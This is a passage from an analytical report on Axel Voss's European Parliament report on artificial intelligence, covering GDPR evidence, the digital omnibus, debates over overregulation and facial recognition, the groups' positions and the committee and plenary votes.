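*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American firms, the EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The researchers estimated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

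*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store and that half as many new ones arrived. This evidence is less secure because apps are generally available worldwide, so it is hard to find a comparison group that the law did not affect.

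Together these studies support part of Voss's argument, that the GDPR makes data more expensive to use and probably discourages some new products. They do not show that it caused Europe to fall behind in AI, because neither study measured AI development. Some of the reduction in stored data is also what lawmakers intended. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so its costs do not fall only on European firms.

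By Voss's own figures in paragraph 93, private investment in AI in 2018 was €3.4 billion in the EU and €31 billion in the US. The GDPR began to apply only in May of that year, so it can hardly explain most of the gap.

### The GDPR changes in the digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission returned to the idea of amending the GDPR. Its digital omnibus included one bill on the AI Act and another on data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Commission promoted the package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. MEPs approved the AI Act changes in June 2026, as the European Parliament announced, but the GDPR changes have moved more slowly.

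The central proposal on AI would amend the GDPR to state that developers may rely on "legitimate interests" to train and operate AI systems, unless people's rights outweigh those interests or another law requires consent. Developers would have to minimise the data and give people an unconditional right to object. The EDPB already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify AI training after a case-by-case assessment, so the change would largely give developers more certainty about an option they already have.

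Another proposed exception covers sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a training set even though the developer tried to keep it out. It would not help the hospital, which wants to use health data deliberately. The hospital would gain more from the Commission's research proposals. These would confirm that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose, and would excuse researchers from informing each person when that would take disproportionate effort.

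The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not realistically identify the person, even if another organisation could. A company that received coded scans without the key might then have fallen outside the GDPR.

Like Voss's full draft, these proposals would make secondary use of data easier and relax the duty to inform people. The right to object works like his opt-out, but it would cover private companies training AI for profit, whereas he had limited the opt-out to public bodies and their partners. The Commission was more cautious than Voss on data minimisation, keeping the principle he wanted to replace. Its proposals still went well beyond the adopted report, in which the committee had not asked for any amendment to the GDPR.

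Voss has continued to argue for broader reform. He published a position paper, *Fixing the GDPR*, in May 2021. In 2025 he proposed dividing the GDPR into tiers, with lighter duties for most small businesses and stricter ones for companies that depend on large-scale data processing. The omnibus rule on AI training would instead apply to developers of every size.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that the states want to make AI training easier but keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes. A company holding coded scans would therefore be less likely to escape the GDPR than under the Commission's proposal.

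Critics think the Council's version still gives AI companies too much. The privacy organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the change "digital expropriation" of Europeans and said it creates "massive loopholes". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, similarly described a position that opens personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy. The strength of these criticisms depends largely on the right to object, which protects people only if they know a developer has their data and can contact the developer before training ends.

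Some of the criticism concerns workers. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, as Turki (2026) reported in *Digitaler Omnibus*. Uber drivers, for example, have used GDPR requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. Turki also noted that the Commission proposed the package without a comprehensive impact assessment. Voss, in the full draft, and the committee, in paragraph 123, had both asked for thorough assessments before any new digital proposal.

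MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them for their effect on privacy. The Greens score +17 and the Social Democrats and the Left +12 each, although these scores depend on the site's judgement of what protects privacy. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a common text, and as of early December 2026 the GDPR's rules on AI training remain unchanged.

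## Warnings against overregulation and the dispute among MEPs

Voss's complaints about the GDPR were part of a wider argument that Europe regulates new technology too much and too early. In paragraph 6 of the official draft, he called the global technology race "a fight for survival" for the EU and said it risked becoming a "digital colony" of China, the US and other states. When he presented the draft to AIDA, he warned members that without action "our companies will be sidelined", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament*. If falling behind threatens the EU's survival, almost any rule that slows developers looks hard to justify, whatever harm it prevents.

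### The case for fewer rules

In paragraph 61, Voss argued for restraint because lawmaking is often slower than technology and because many policymakers call for "categorical bans" without first analysing whether a ban is necessary and proportionate. He feared this would hamper innovation and could even damage security and fundamental rights. He did not name any policymaker or ban, but he probably meant bans on biometric AI, such as facial recognition, because his next paragraph defends the technology.

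The other reason was financial (55). Investors have to decide whether to fund an AI product before anyone knows if it will succeed. Overly cautious safety standards and paperwork increase their potential losses, so some products never get funded. This is plausible, especially for a start-up that has compliance costs but no revenue. However, Voss began the same paragraph by saying that AI companies face legal uncertainty because the single market lacks established AI standards. Companies facing that uncertainty need clearer rules, and possibly more of them.

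In the full draft, Voss summed up his approach as regulating "as much as necessary, as little as possible". Few MEPs would object to that principle, because their disagreement was over what was necessary. His practical proposals were more controversial. He called for far fewer new EU laws and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products for a limited time under special conditions, outside the strict application of the rules. In paragraph 142 of the official draft, he wanted to use sandboxes for AI applications that carry some risk but could do a lot of public good.

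He applied the same reasoning to defence. In paragraph 154, he argued that purely military and national security uses of AI should be exempt from civilian AI law because the EU's adversaries have no such constraints.

### What the committee kept and what it added

The committee dropped the phrases "fight for survival" and "digital colony". In paragraph 6 of the adopted report, it warned that the EU could end up following "rules and standards set by others". It still accepted that regulation can do damage, and wrote in paragraph 9 that legal frameworks must not impose "unjustified barriers" on European companies.

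The committee kept several of Voss's requests in a milder form. It wanted digital laws to be proportionate and to spare small firms, start-ups and researchers unnecessary paperwork (121). It asked the Commission to review and enforce existing laws before proposing new ones (122), and to check in its impact assessments for overlaps and conflicts with existing law (123). These requests concern how the EU makes laws and do not include the limit Voss had wanted on how many it may pass.

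The committee also kept the sandboxes but put them under the supervision of public authorities (129). The liberal group, Renew Europe (2022), backed this version and described sandboxes as a testbed under "controlled and supervised forms". In a supervised sandbox, a company gets early advice and the regulator learns how the product works. Voss's version would have helped companies mainly by relaxing the rules, which is riskier for the people they test their products on. Lawmakers chose supervised sandboxes in the AI Act of 2024. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

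The committee added the precautionary principle, which does not appear in Voss's official draft. The principle allows lawmakers to act against a serious possible harm before scientists are certain about it. Paragraphs 19 and 85 refer to it, and paragraph 19 combines it with the risk-based approach. The two are compatible because EU law requires precautionary measures to be proportionate too. The principle matters most when evidence is limited. Voss wanted lawmakers to analyse the need for a ban before imposing one, whereas the precautionary principle lets them act while some of the evidence is still missing. The committee did not specify how serious or how likely a harm must be to justify precautionary action.

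The discrimination that the committee named in paragraph 16 was already taking place. This was probably the committee's best answer to Voss, who had written that many fears about AI rest on speculative ideas such as superintelligence (13). Lawmakers do not need the precautionary principle to act on harm that has already happened, so his warning about premature rules has little force where the damage is documented.

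### Does regulation explain why Europe is behind?

The adopted report contains evidence of a lag. Only 7% of EU companies used AI in 2020, and the EU received 7% of €25 billion in annual equity investment, or about €1.75 billion. But these figures don't show what caused the gap. The EU had no AI law in 2020, and the Commission did not propose one until April 2021. If regulation caused the gap, it must have done so through older laws such as the GDPR or through fear of future laws.

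Voss's own figures suggest several other causes:

- **Capital.** Venture capital and private equity funding came to €12.3 billion in the US, €4.8 billion in China and €1.2 billion in the EU (93).
- **Skills.** More than 70% of businesses said that a lack of staff with digital and AI skills was an obstacle to investment (75).
- **Infrastructure.** A quarter of people in the EU could connect to a 5G network, compared with 76% in the US (97).
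- **Takeovers.** American firms bought 130 AI companies in 2020, while EU firms bought 30 (88).

The EU was also home to 22% of new AI companies, twice China's share (87). This hardly supports the claim that European rules stop people from founding AI companies, although the rules may still make it harder for those companies to grow.

Differences within Europe are another problem for the overregulation argument. Voss wrote in paragraph 89 that northern Europe was very advanced in AI "even by global standards", while the south and east lagged behind. The same EU laws apply in all these regions, so they cannot easily explain the difference. EU laws could still be holding every region back, and national rules and enforcement vary. To measure a rule's effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without it, as some economists have done for the GDPR. Neither Voss nor the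 committee cited such a comparison for AI.

After the plenary vote, Voss himself said that "the number one barrier certainly is market fragmentation", because it holds back cross-border investment and data exchange (Science|Business, *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence*, 2022). In paragraph 90 of the draft, he had already complained of 27 different national AI strategies. Fragmentation is partly a regulatory problem, but the usual remedy is a single EU law that replaces the national ones, so Voss's evidence supports his call for uniform rules better than his call for fewer rules.

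The committee added its own explanation in paragraph 5, writing that digital markets tend to concentrate, so a few platforms, most of them American, can attract the best ideas, talent and companies. Lighter regulation would not change that and might help the dominant firms as much as their European challengers.

### Facial recognition in public places

The argument about premature bans was most concrete on facial recognition. Some uses are fairly uncontroversial, such as unlocking a phone, where the software compares one face with one stored image and the owner has agreed. Live recognition in a public place, however, scans everyone who passes and compares each face with a watchlist, so the police process the faces of many people they do not suspect of anything.

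Voss did not separate these cases clearly. In paragraph 62 he wrote that using AI to collect biometric data can be "highly appropriate and beneficial", and his examples ranged from identifying victims of human trafficking to penalising illegal parking. In the next paragraph he acknowledged that such technologies had already led to "serious wrongdoing" within the EU. But in paragraph 151 he wanted the police to make full use of digital technology, including "real-time facial recognition in select locations", against serious crime.

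He also suggested in paragraph 151 that carefully developed algorithms may be more neutral than police officers. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 69, where he concluded that no algorithm is completely impartial, because algorithms pick up the prejudices of the society they learn from.

Voss's position also conflicted with a recent vote in Parliament. On 6 October 2021, four weeks before the date on his draft, MEPs adopted a resolution on police use of AI by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. EACCNY's *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*, a copy of a press release on the vote, shows that MEPs opposed automated recognition in public spaces. Voss listed the resolution among the documents at the start of his draft but did not explain why he departed from it.

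The Commission's AI Act proposal was between the two positions, because it banned live recognition by the police but allowed exceptions for certain purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. Voss's limit was on where recognition could be used, and "select locations" could mean a single airport or every railway station in a country.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, said at a Euractiv event in March 2022 that remote biometric identification requires a massive technical infrastructure, and "once we start to build it, it will exist", Bertuzzi reported. His argument applies to both kinds of limit. The police cannot search a crowd for a missing child unless the cameras and software are already there, and a later government could use the same equipment for other purposes. Supporters of the exceptions can reply that courts and regulators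 are able to control how the police use it, but that control would have to last for as long as the cameras stay up.

In the end the committee neither repeated Voss's support for live facial recognition nor called for a ban. In the paragraphs on law enforcement, just before paragraph 275, it recognised that AI can help the police fight crime, but warned that misuse can lead to automated discrimination. It also asked for meaningful human oversight and a way to challenge decisions. According to Parliament's official summary, MEPs said elsewhere in the resolution that AI can pave the way for mass surveillance, and asked the Commission and member states not to fund research into such systems.

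The AI Act of 2024 settled the matter much as the Commission had proposed. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live biometric recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent serious threats or locate suspects in serious crimes.

### What the groups wanted

Progressive groups objected to both the whole draft and particular paragraphs. Bertuzzi reported that they thought Voss had focused too much on international competition and on the idea that Europe was bound to fall behind. Some colleagues also accused him of trying to link AIDA's report to the AI Act. This helps explain why MEPs fought so hard over a non-binding text, since negotiators on the AI Act could quote whatever Parliament said about facial recognition or sandboxes in May 2022.

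MEPs tabled more than 1,100 amendments. In the first, which appears in the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021), Pernando Barrena Arza and two colleagues proposed on behalf of the Left to add Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which guarantees the protection of personal data, to the legal texts listed at the top of the report. The adopted version includes the article, so the Left got at least this change, though it later opposed the report.

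By 10 February 2022, less than six weeks before the committee vote, negotiators had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second. Mangin reports in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated* that Voss told members the same issues kept causing disagreement, including data protection and whether to mention China by name. Voss added that the liberals had "made an effort".

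At that meeting, Brando Benifei, for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), welcomed the improvements to the first part but said "a lot of work remains to be done". His group's main concern was surveillance. On the day of the plenary vote, he said the S&D wanted to avoid "turning Europe into a surveillance society", in a statement that IEU Monitoring (2022) republished. He promised to keep fighting biometric recognition in public spaces and the surveillance of workers. His colleague Ibán García del Blanco nevertheless called the report "very balanced".

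The liberals in Renew Europe were closer to Voss on innovation but did not want AIDA to decide how the police may use AI. Andrus Ansip, their negotiator, argued in February that the report should leave law enforcement for Parliament to debate later. The report more or less did this on facial recognition. Ansip also asked his colleagues to "be positive about AI and focus on the facts". Svenja Hahn, the group's coordinator, wanted the AI Act to support start-ups while guaranteeing civil rights.

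Green MEP Damian Boeselager was pleased with the "strong language" on access to data for researchers, start-ups and small firms, Bertuzzi reported. Another Green MEP, Marcel Kolaja, was working on the AI Act for Parliament's culture committee and wanted a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. He said Parliament should not give "a blank cheque" to a government that wants to track and persecute its own citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Marcel Kolaja calls for a ban on facial recognition* (2022).

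The Left and the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) were unhappy for opposite reasons. Barrena Arza of The Left said in the February debate that the report still lacked "all the safeguards for the preservation of democracy" and that his group wanted "higher standards". Geert Bourgeois of the ECR warned that "we should not over-regulate and burden our companies".

Voss and his EPP colleagues accepted the compromises, but in the plenary debate on 3 May he again warned that Europeans could end up living in "digital colonies", the phrase that the committee had removed from his text. Mangin reports in *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030* that several other MEPs raised concerns about facial recognition and surveillance during the debate.

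### The votes

The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) records that the committee adopted all the compromise amendments on the morning of 22 March, and that the competing amendments they covered lapsed. MEPs therefore never voted on many of the rival proposals, and the final vote shows only which of them found the whole package acceptable. The plenary figures below come from HowTheyVote.eu.

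| Group | Committee, 22 March | Plenary: for | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 9 for | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 6 for | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 5 for | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 for | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 3 abstained | 22 | 2 | 34 |
| ECR (conservative) | 3 abstained | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| The Left | 2 against | 0 | 26 | 8 |
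| Non-attached | 2 for | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **25 for, 2 against, 6 abstained** | **495** | **34** | **102** |

The four groups from the centre-right to the Greens supplied 445 of the 495 votes in favour. They could agree partly because the text left out the two issues they disagreed on most, GDPR reform and live facial recognition. The Left's opposition fits Barrena Arza's complaint about safeguards, and the ECR's abstention fits Bourgeois's worry about burdens on business, although both men spoke before the text was final. The far-right group was divided, possibly along national lines. Its largest delegations were Italian and French, and 29 of the 69 Italian MEPs who took part in the vote abstained, compared with 5 of the 68 French MEPs.

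Some accounts of the outcome overstate Voss's success. Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss' report adopted in European Parliament committee* described the adopted report as including his preference for a European AI Board and his use of complexity and autonomy as criteria for high-risk systems, but the committee had dropped all of these. Bertuzzi reported that Voss got his text on sandboxes and law enforcement through, which is only partly true because the committee had added supervision to the text on sandboxes and warnings about discrimination to the text on law enforcement.

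The EPP Group went further in a later brochure, in which Voss and Eva Maydell, the group's coordinator on AIDA, wrote that they had prevented "additional unnecessary regulatory burdens" and that "all of our innovation-promoting points" had ended up in AIDA's roadmap. But the adopted report, which the brochure reprints, omits four proposals from Voss's drafts: an exclusion for AI sold between businesses, a revision of the GDPR, exemptions from competition law for companies that pool data, and sandboxes outside the strict application of the rules.
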